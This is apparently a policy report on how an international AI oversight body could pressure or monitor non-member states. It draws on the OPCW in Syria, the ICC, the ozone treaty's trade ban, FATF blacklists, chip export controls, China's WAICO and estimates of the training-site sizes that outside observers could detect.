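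Besides limiting trade in certain chemicals with non-members, the convention has a rule for alleged chemical attacks that involve a non-member or take place on territory that no member controls. In these cases, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General and put its resources at his disposal if he asks. The Secretary-General has had a mandate to investigate such allegations since the 1980s, and any UN member can request an investigation. But he needs permission to enter the country, and he can investigate only the use of chemical weapons, not a stockpile. An AI body with a similar rule could investigate an attack by AI agents running in a non-member's data centre, but not the training of the model behind them.

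### How Syria joined

In March 2013 the Syrian government asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Ban put together a team that included OPCW experts. Syria and the UN then argued for months about which sites the team could visit, and it did not reach Damascus until 18 August.

Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The inspectors were already in Damascus for the earlier case, and Syria let them into Ghouta within a week. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

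By then the United States had threatened to bomb Syria. President Obama announced on 31 August that he had decided on a strike but would first ask Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 14 September Syria submitted its accession to the convention, and the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a timetable for destroying the stockpile by mid-2014.

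On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which backed the OPCW's plan for rapid destruction (Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026)). The resolution obliged Syria to give inspectors unfettered access, even though the convention did not bind Syria until October. It also said the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply. The threat was weaker than it sounds because any measures needed another vote, which Russia could veto.

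Syria joined the chemical weapons body because the United States threatened to attack it and Russia, its protector, wanted it to join. The American threat alone might have led only to air strikes, which would not have given inspectors access to the weapons. Russia had shown little interest in disarming Syria before the threat. For a state hosting a suspicious data centre, the nearest equivalent would be a demand that both the United States and China supported.

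The threat also raises the question of whether Syria's accession was valid, since a treaty is void if a state joins it under an unlawful threat of force, and the Council had not authorised an American strike. The question has had no practical effect, because Syria has not tried to disown the convention and resolution 2118 would have bound it anyway.

### Chemical attacks after Syria had joined

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried the last of them out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war. The OPCW (2026) reports that the countries that received the chemicals have destroyed them all. Inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to a later OPCW report (2026). Syria, a UN member that had never accepted chemical inspections, gave up most of its known arsenal within a year. Neither the IAEA nor the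 Council has achieved the same with a nuclear-armed non-member.

But the declaration was incomplete. Syria listed 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The attacks also continued. UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, as L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts. Syria and Russia denied it.

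In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify the attackers. The investigation blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia rejected the finding on Khan Shaykhun and vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation's mandate, which ended in November 2017. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks in February 2017, so the Council never carried out the threat in resolution 2118.

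The OPCW's members then voted by 82 to 24, at a special conference in June 2018, to give the organisation itself the power to identify attackers. Russia objected that only the Security Council could do so, but no member has a veto at the OPCW. The OPCW's new investigation team could not enter Syria, so it worked from interviews, samples, satellite images and other evidence. In its first report, in April 2020, it held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017.

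In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not respond. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, according to Diplomat Magazine. The convention doesn't allow members to expel a state, and expulsion would have left Syria with fewer obligations. The suspension was a mild punishment for killing people with gas, and there is little sign that it changed the government's behaviour.

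### Syria since the fall of Assad

After Assad's fall in December 2024, the new authorities opened Syria to the OPCW. An Executive Council decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), contrasts this with "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. Syria's representative told the Security Council that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites by January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May the teams found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets.

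Syria's suspended rights proved more useful as an incentive for the new government than as a punishment for the old one. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every outstanding measure before it could vote again. In *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the OPCW's members instead let the Executive Council restore the rights on the basis of progress, and stated that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026).

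The work in Syria is not finished. Asharq Al-Awsat reported on 24 November that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August and found more suspected weapons equipment early in November. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and wants a timetable for ending the exceptional measures it is still under (Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*). As with the suspected reactor, inspectors learned most after the government that had hidden the programme fell.

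### The Court's two routes to non-members

The ICC has 125 member states, which do not include the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives it two main ways to reach people from non-members:

- **Crimes on a member's territory:** Under Article 12, the ICC can try anyone for a crime committed in a member state, whatever the suspect's nationality.
- **Referral by the Security Council:** Under Article 13(b), the Council can use Chapter VII to refer a situation to the prosecutor, even if the crimes took place in a non-member and its own citizens committed them.

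A non-member can also accept the ICC's jurisdiction over particular crimes without joining, as Ukraine did in 2014.

The ICC has no police force and depends on national authorities to carry out its warrants (Libnanews, *CPI*, 2026). Member states must arrest suspects, but non-members generally have no such duty unless the UN Security Council imposes one.

### Darfur and Libya

In March 2005 the Security Council referred the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the ICC. Eleven members voted in favour, and four abstained, including the United States and China. The resolution ordered Sudan to cooperate but only urged other states to do so. It also left the costs to the ICC's members and voluntary donors.

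In 2009 the ICC issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It added genocide charges in 2010. Al-Bashir stayed in power and kept travelling. ICC members that received him without arresting him included Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda, South Africa and Jordan. In June 2015 a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it considered whether he should be arrested, but he flew home from a military airbase.

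Some of these governments argued that al-Bashir had immunity as the head of a state outside the ICC. The African Union had told its members not to cooperate in his arrest. In 2019, in a case about Jordan, the ICC's appeal judges ruled that he had no such immunity. The court had reported several of the governments to the Security Council, which took no action against them. In December 2014 the prosecutor suspended active investigations in Darfur and complained about the Council's inaction. Sudan's army overthrew al-Bashir in April 2019 but did not send him to The Hague.

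The referral has led to one conviction. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader, fled Sudan and gave himself up in the Central African Republic in 2020. The ICC convicted him of 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity in October 2025 and sentenced him to 20 years in prison that December. This was the ICC's first conviction in a case the Council had referred, and it came more than 20 years after the vote.

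The Council unanimously referred Libya to the ICC in February 2011, less than two weeks after an uprising began against its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. By June the ICC had issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. A militia captured Saif al-Islam, but Libya never handed him over. The ICC let Libya try al-Senussi, and a Libyan court sentenced him to death in 2015.

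Even states that support the ICC have sometimes failed to help it. In January 2025 Italy arrested Osama Njeem, a Libyan police commander wanted for murder and torture, and then flew him home on a government aircraft. Germany, however, arrested another Libyan suspect, Khaled El Hishri, that July and surrendered him in December. Libya, which is not a member, accepted the ICC's jurisdiction in May 2025 for crimes committed up to the end of 2027, extending the authority that the UN Security Council had imposed on it 14 years earlier.

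Referral gave the ICC jurisdiction in both countries but did not secure their cooperation. The Council had the power to order Sudan to hand over its president, but it did nothing when Sudan refused. An AI body that persuaded the Council to order inspections of a data centre could also find that the Council did nothing if the state refused. It would also have less time. A war crimes suspect may be arrested many years later, when he travels or his government falls, but in that time an AI developer would have finished training its model and might have given away copies.

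In May 2014, Russia and China vetoed a French draft resolution, supported by the Security Council's other 13 members, that would have referred the conflict in Syria to the ICC. Eight months earlier, both had voted for resolution 2118, which required Syria to eliminate its chemical weapons. Russia was willing to have its ally's declared weapons removed but not to expose Syrian leaders to prosecution.

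### Crimes on a member's territory

The ICC needs no Security Council vote to prosecute a crime committed in a member state. In 2018 its judges applied this rule to the deportation of the Rohingya minority from Myanmar, which is not a member. They held that the ICC had jurisdiction because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member, and the crossing was part of the crime.

The same reasoning could help an AI body. If AI agents in a non-member's data centre shut down hospitals in a member state, part of the attack would take place on the member's territory. The members could therefore agree, without the non-member's consent, to investigate such attacks together and prosecute anyone responsible whom they could arrest. They would be pooling powers that each already has over crimes on its own territory. But these powers would apply only after harm had occurred, and they would not let investigators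 into the data centre.

The ICC has also used its territorial jurisdiction against leaders of powerful states. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Ukraine was not yet a member but had accepted the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. In 2024 the ICC issued one for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu over alleged crimes in Gaza, on the basis that Palestine had joined in 2015 (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk*, 2026). Both men deny the accusations, and no state has arrested either. Tajikistan, an ICC member, has twice failed to arrest Putin during a visit and gave notice on 20 November 2026 that it was leaving the ICC, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). The warrants have had some effect on travel. In 2023 Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa,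 whose government faced legal pressure to arrest him.

Withdrawing from the ICC does not protect a state's leaders from prosecution for earlier crimes. The Philippines left in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over killings that took place before then in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025, after he had left office and his family had fallen out with his successor. His trial in The Hague was due to open on 30 November 2026. An AI treaty could likewise keep jurisdiction over violations a state committed before leaving, though enforcement would still depend on a later government's willingness to cooperate.

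### American sanctions on the Court

Besides refusing to join the ICC, the United States accuses it of overstepping its mandate by pursuing officials from non-members such as Israel and the United States. By August 2026, the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and four current or former members of the prosecutor's office, according to the Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). Those sanctioned cannot enter the United States and have trouble using ordinary banking services. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost access to her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

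On 9 October the United States extended the sanctions to the whole ICC. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* (2026)). Temporary licences allow some payments, including salaries and members' contributions, until 7 April 2027. The ICC has begun to replace Microsoft software on some of its computers. An AI oversight body would probably depend even more than the ICC on American cloud services and chips, so the United States could disrupt its work similarly.

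The United States wants the ICC to have power only over nationals of its members, so the court could no longer try other countries' nationals for crimes committed on members' territory. Diplomats told Reuters that members were unlikely to accept this but might clarify the rules on heads of state from non-members. One idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions (*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026)). The United States is also urging members to leave. Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan decided to do so within a year, though Human Rights Watch cautions that American pressure does not explain every case.

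Russia and China share some of the American objections. At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump declared that state consent was "of paramount importance" and that the ICC and "other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). The declaration is not binding and does not mention AI, but three of the five states with a Security Council veto have now endorsed the principle of state consent, which a non-member would use to keep an AI body out.

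### What the two bodies can require of AI companies

Neither body can compel an AI company to submit its models for testing. The OPCW published a report in March 2026 on how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it wants AI companies to work with it. But Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety evaluations or consult it before releasing a model. The convention binds governments, which must stop people and companies under their control from making chemical weapons. The OPCW could ask the United States to obtain the information, but the United States would decide whether to do so.

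In theory, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could request a challenge inspection of a data centre in another member state if it suspected the government of using an AI model there to develop a nerve agent. The inspectors could look for evidence of the nerve agent, but the host could log off computers that it said were unrelated. The inspectors would have no mandate to examine whether the model could carry out cyberattacks or help design biological weapons.

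The ICC can prosecute only individuals, so it could charge a chief executive who knowingly helped an army commit genocide, but not the company itself. It could ask a member state to obtain the company's records as evidence, but a company based in the United States could refuse to provide them, and the ICC could not make the American government force the company to hand them over.

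## Do trade bans and blacklists bring outsiders in?

A government that refuses inspectors and ignores a court may still join a treaty to protect its trade. Three systems put such pressure on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits which chemicals non-members can buy, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists that make banks wary of the countries on them. Nearly every state has joined the two treaties or accepted FATF's standards, but trade pressure explains only part of that participation.

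### The Montreal Protocol's ban and its fund

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut and later stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The drafters worried that factories would move to countries outside the treaty and export from there. Article 4 therefore required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. In 1993 members also began to bar non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs.

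The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered barring goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A club of states that tried to bar software written with the help of an uncertified AI model would face much the same difficulty.

A non-member could avoid the ban without joining if the members' conference found that it followed the rules and had supplied data to show this. To protect its exports, Taiwan, which could not join, cut its use of CFCs on the treaty's schedule.

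Poorer states had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer states had caused. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 members added a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 2009 every UN member had joined, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

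It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved. The best evidence for its effect is probably South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, had been building up its own CFC production, and joined in 1992, just before the wider restrictions took effect. China and India, however, bargained mainly over money. Joining also became cheaper for everyone as chemical companies developed substitutes. The United States, the leading producer, had good reason to act whatever others did. A 1988 government study estimated that acting alone would bring the country over a trillion dollars in benefits and cost it $21 billion. Few governments have a comparable estimate for limiting AI.

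### Why a trade threat can work

The economist Scott Barrett examined the ozone ban in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). He argues that a threatened trade restriction must leave the outsider worse off than joining would, and that members must be better off imposing it than dropping it. Many sanctions fail the second condition because members lose trade too. The ozone ban met it because, if members had kept trading, their CFC industry would have moved abroad without any gain for the ozone layer.

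In Barrett's model, a credible threat to ban trade with outsiders can bring every country in, and members then never have to carry it out. But the threat works only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

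Whether trade restrictions bring outsiders in depends on how many members impose them. Suppose there are 30 identical states. A state loses 8 units by joining, and a non-member loses 1 unit for each member that restricts trade with it. If nobody has joined, a state that joins alone loses 8 and avoids no losses, so nobody joins. If all 30 have joined, a state that leaves saves 8 but loses 29, so nobody leaves. Joining becomes the better choice once nine members restrict trade, because a state that stays out then loses 9.

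Now suppose that a rival bloc offers non-members new trade that replaces up to 5 of what they lose.

| Members restricting trade | Cost of staying out | Cost of staying out with a rival bloc | Cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 13 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

With the rival bloc, a state gains from joining only once fourteen members restrict trade. A fund that paid 3 of the 8 units that joining costs would lower that threshold to eleven, or to six without the bloc. The first members would still join at a loss unless they valued the treaty's purpose for its own sake or the treaty took effect only once enough others had ratified it. Real states also differ in size, so losing the American market might cost an outsider as much as losing a dozen small ones.

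In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled how tariffs might draw countries into a climate agreement. He divided the world into 15 regions. Club members would set a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. No club survived without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff fell far short of that.

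Nordhaus put the tariff on all goods because a charge on their carbon content alone would affect too little trade to change a government's mind. A club that barred only AI products, as in the plan for certifying states' regulation, would have the same problem, although withholding chips as well would put more pressure on non-members. Nordhaus also assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. China has already shown that it can retaliate over chips. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and suspended them only after a truce with Washington.

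### Limits on chemical sales to non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Members may never supply non-members with Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. In April 2000 they also stopped trading with non-members in Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts. A non-member can still buy these if its government certifies who will use them and for what, and promises not to pass them on.

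The prospect of these limits had some influence on the United States. Its chemical manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and they lobbied for the treaty. President Clinton also campaigned hard for Senate approval, on security grounds. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Membership grew from 87 states that month to 193, but many of these states had no chemical weapons and little reason to refuse.

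Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt links its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons, and lost sales of a few chemicals are unlikely to outweigh that concern. In the example's terms, nearly all possible members already restrict trade, but the total loss from staying out is still below 8. Syria stayed out for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban began and joined only under threat of attack.

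The certificates for Schedule 3 chemicals would be a useful model for chips. Members could sell chips to a hospital or university in a non-member state if that state's government named the user and allowed checks on the chips' location. But a certificate depends on the honesty of the government that issues it, and chips are easier to repurpose than most chemicals.

### How a financial blacklist reaches non-members

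FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have accepted its standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, according to FATF (2026). Most belong to regional bodies that had little part in writing the rules they follow. Experts visit a country for about ten working days, and FATF's members discuss their report some months later. FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list if the country promises to fix them, or on its blacklist if it does not cooperate.

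The grey list works through banks and imposes no formal restrictions on transactions. Banks must check their customers and face heavy fines if they don't. Many treat a customer from a listed country as a higher risk, so they ask more questions, delay payments or end the relationship. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this "market enforcement". Banks in the listed country then often press their government for stricter laws to get the country off the list.

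Researchers disagree about how much money a country loses when it is grey-listed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. It used lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose which other influences to control for, such as economic growth and American interest rates. Money began to leave some countries a few quarters before the announcement, and inflows recovered fairly quickly after the initial fall.

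*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a much smaller effect. It covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and also used machine learning to choose controls. After a listing, banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The study also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, to separate the effect of the listing from that of the weaknesses that led to it, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Leaving the list restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

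This estimate is smaller partly because it is meant to measure only the effect of the formal listing, not everything that investors learn during the evaluation. It covers only recorded flows, so some of the missing money may have moved through cryptocurrency or informal channels.

Payment records are consistent with this. Kida and Paetzold's review of earlier work includes evidence from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, that countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments after being listed but sent about as many as before.

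Other researchers have found no reliable effect. Morse had estimated that listing cut cross-border bank lending to a country by around 15 per cent, but gaps in the data left her with only ten listed countries. When the other researchers dropped the control variables, which raised the number of observations from 656 to 2,680, the effect almost disappeared. They also found no fall in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid, and suggested that banks rely more on detailed profiles of individual clients than on a list of countries. The 2026 study has the most careful analysis of timing, so a modest loss seems more likely than none, but the large early estimates now look doubtful.

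### What the lists did to national laws

The evidence on law reform is stronger. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse reported that almost all listed countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Her *Appendix for “Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing”* models how soon countries passed such laws, in samples of 87 to 137 countries. At any given time, a listed country that had not yet passed them was roughly six to ten times as likely to do so as a similar unlisted one. In most of the models, the effect was larger in countries whose banks did more business abroad.

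FATF had 57 countries on its lists at some point between February 2010 and June 2016, including Iran and North Korea, which had been listed since 2007. It had removed 46 of them by the end of that period. However, FATF told each country which laws to change and removed the country once it had changed them, so these figures mainly show that governments can pass a law when they have a strong reason to.

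Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam all left FATF's list between 2013 and 2016, but *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, includes them again. Algeria, which left in 2016, and Namibia, which left in 2015, also returned, and both came off for a second time that month. FATF now looks harder at whether laws work in practice, which may explain some of these cases, but passing laws was clearly not enough to keep these countries off the list.

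Iran and North Korea have stayed on FATF's blacklist throughout. Both were already under heavy sanctions and had little foreign banking left to lose. Power also protects some states from blacklisting. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine and confirmed in February 2026 that the suspension still stood, but it did not grant Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

FATF's lists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Morse says some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, though other banking rules also contributed. For a time, banks stopped serving Vanuatu and Nauru altogether. She doubts that FATF foresaw these effects when it began the current lists.

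An AI body could publish a similar list of states that refused its evaluators. Chip sellers and cloud companies might then treat customers there as risky, but only if their own governments fined them for supplying a dangerous project. Otherwise, most would have little reason to turn away a paying customer. The developer that the body was worried about might lose its cloud service, but so might a hospital in the same country.

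### What members of an AI body could withhold

The table applies these cases to the data centre in a state that has not joined.

| What the host needs | Can members withhold it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, because few companies can make them | Chips already installed keep working, and smugglers can bring in more |
| Chipmaking equipment | Yes, especially the most advanced machines | It takes years to have much effect |
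| Cloud services | Yes, and almost at once | A host with its own data centre may not need them |
| Customers in member states | Yes, by law | Regulators may struggle to trace the AI inside a product |
| Published weights and methods | No | Anyone may already have a copy |

The American controls on chip sales to China are the largest test so far of withholding AI hardware. They have made advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip shortage was a bigger problem for his company than money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. The controls probably account for some of that gap, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

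There are many ways round the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centres abroad, which lets them use chips that never enter China.

China is developing its own suppliers. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia told investors that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre chips, and that this had helped competitors attract more customers and developers. Beijing contributed by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products. In July 2026 China's Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to train large models. Chipmaking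 equipment is harder to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced type of machine, but that the machine had not yet produced working chips.

The chip controls also show how hard it is to keep a threat credible. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A seller that loses billions of dollars to a ban will keep asking its government to relax the ban. Barrett's ozone ban had less of this problem because the main CFC producers expected to sell the substitutes.

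None of this directly tests whether withholding chips would persuade a state to join an oversight body. South Korea could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by ratifying the treaty, but Washington has not offered to lift its chip controls if China accepts inspections. A government that sees no way to regain access to foreign chips has more reason to build its own than to change its policy.

### Models that anyone can download

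Members cannot withhold a model once its developer has published the weights. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. A year earlier, using other measures, it had estimated a lag closer to a year. If the three-month estimate still holds, a host that lost access to the leading American models could run something about as capable within a few months, as long as it had enough chips.

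The host would still need large numbers of chips to train its own frontier model or to serve millions of users, so withholding chips would slow its most ambitious projects much more than its everyday use of AI. Members could ask their own developers to stop publishing their best models, but a club without China could not stop releases from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published many of the strongest open-weight models.

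### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 37 members by August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of the G7 or the European Union.

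WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. Its priorities do not include inspections or limits on trade with outsiders. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to InfoCom. A poorer government could therefore get help from WAICO without accepting the checks that a Western-led club might demand.

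It is too early to call the organisation a rival bloc. Any state can join, and António Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kenya and South Africa are members and also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for an institution that could enable verification. SESEC considers it unclear whether members will shape the organisation's standards or simply adopt China's.

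WAICO's value to an excluded state would depend mostly on what China could supply. Chinese open-weight models are already available to everyone. Chips are scarcer. In June 2025 a US official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would go to customers in China. For now, WAICO could probably replace only a small part of the computing power that a large data centre would lose. If Chinese production grows, WAICO could replace much more, and a Western-led club would need more members to have the same effect. If China joined that club and kept to its rules, the excluded state would lose its most likely alternative supplier.

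## Can AI development be detected in a state that admits no inspectors?

Before members of an AI body cut off a state's chip supply or refer it to the Security Council, they need some idea of what it is doing with the chips it already has. In the opening case, they know where the data centre is but not what its chips are computing, and they might not notice a smaller site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025; not yet peer reviewed), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer has described its computing accurately, that its models meet the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody is running a hidden one. A non-member makes no declarations to the body, so there are none to check. From outside, members can search for hidden data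 centres and make informed guesses about the known ones.

### How large a site members would have to find

The time a training run takes depends on how many chips share the work. An H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, roughly half its top speed. Sixteen of them perform 8 × 10^15 a second, so they need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. With 2,000 chips the run takes 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. (Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips because they assume a less precise number format, which the H100 handles twice as fast.)

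The table extends this calculation to other sites and to a run a hundred times larger. The last column is based on estimates by Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 6 hours | 23 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 2 days | 8 months | Probably fairly easy |
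| 2,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 23 days | 6 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 8 months | 63 years | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 4 years | 400 years | Harder still |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. Their proposal for finding smaller ones relies on the host country's authorities, who can demand records and search buildings. Members would not have that help in a non-member state.

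A developer willing to wait six months would need about 130 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, far too few for members to find reliably from outside. It would need about 13,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, and members probably could find that many. Outside detection therefore suits a body that wants to watch only the largest training runs much better than one that wants to enforce a strict limit.

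Better algorithms would soon erode this advantage. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement of a factor of three a year. At that rate, the six-month run that takes 13,000 chips today would take about 1,400 in two years and 160 in four. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

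More efficient chips also make sites smaller. If a new chip did twice as much work for the same electricity, a 7-megawatt site could shrink to 3.5 megawatts and keep the same computing capacity. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could permanently prevent a given level of AI capability from spreading. They think verification should focus on the newest capabilities, so that governments can prepare defences before those capabilities become widely available.

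### What members can learn without the host's consent

Members can start by requiring their own chipmakers, distributors and server companies to hand over several years of sales records, which would give a rough count of the chips delivered to the host. Scher and colleagues expect even secret government programmes have usually bought chips through channels that investigators can trace. Members could use this method now, but it misses smuggled chips and any the host makes itself. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days, if one developer had them all.

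In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart recommend prioritising chip tracking over searching for data centres. Few companies make the chips, while covert data centres may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. The report still recommends monitoring both chips and data centres.

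Satellite images are most useful for large sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a big footprint, its own electrical substation and a lot of waste heat, which infrared cameras can detect. Images taken during construction may give members months of warning. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

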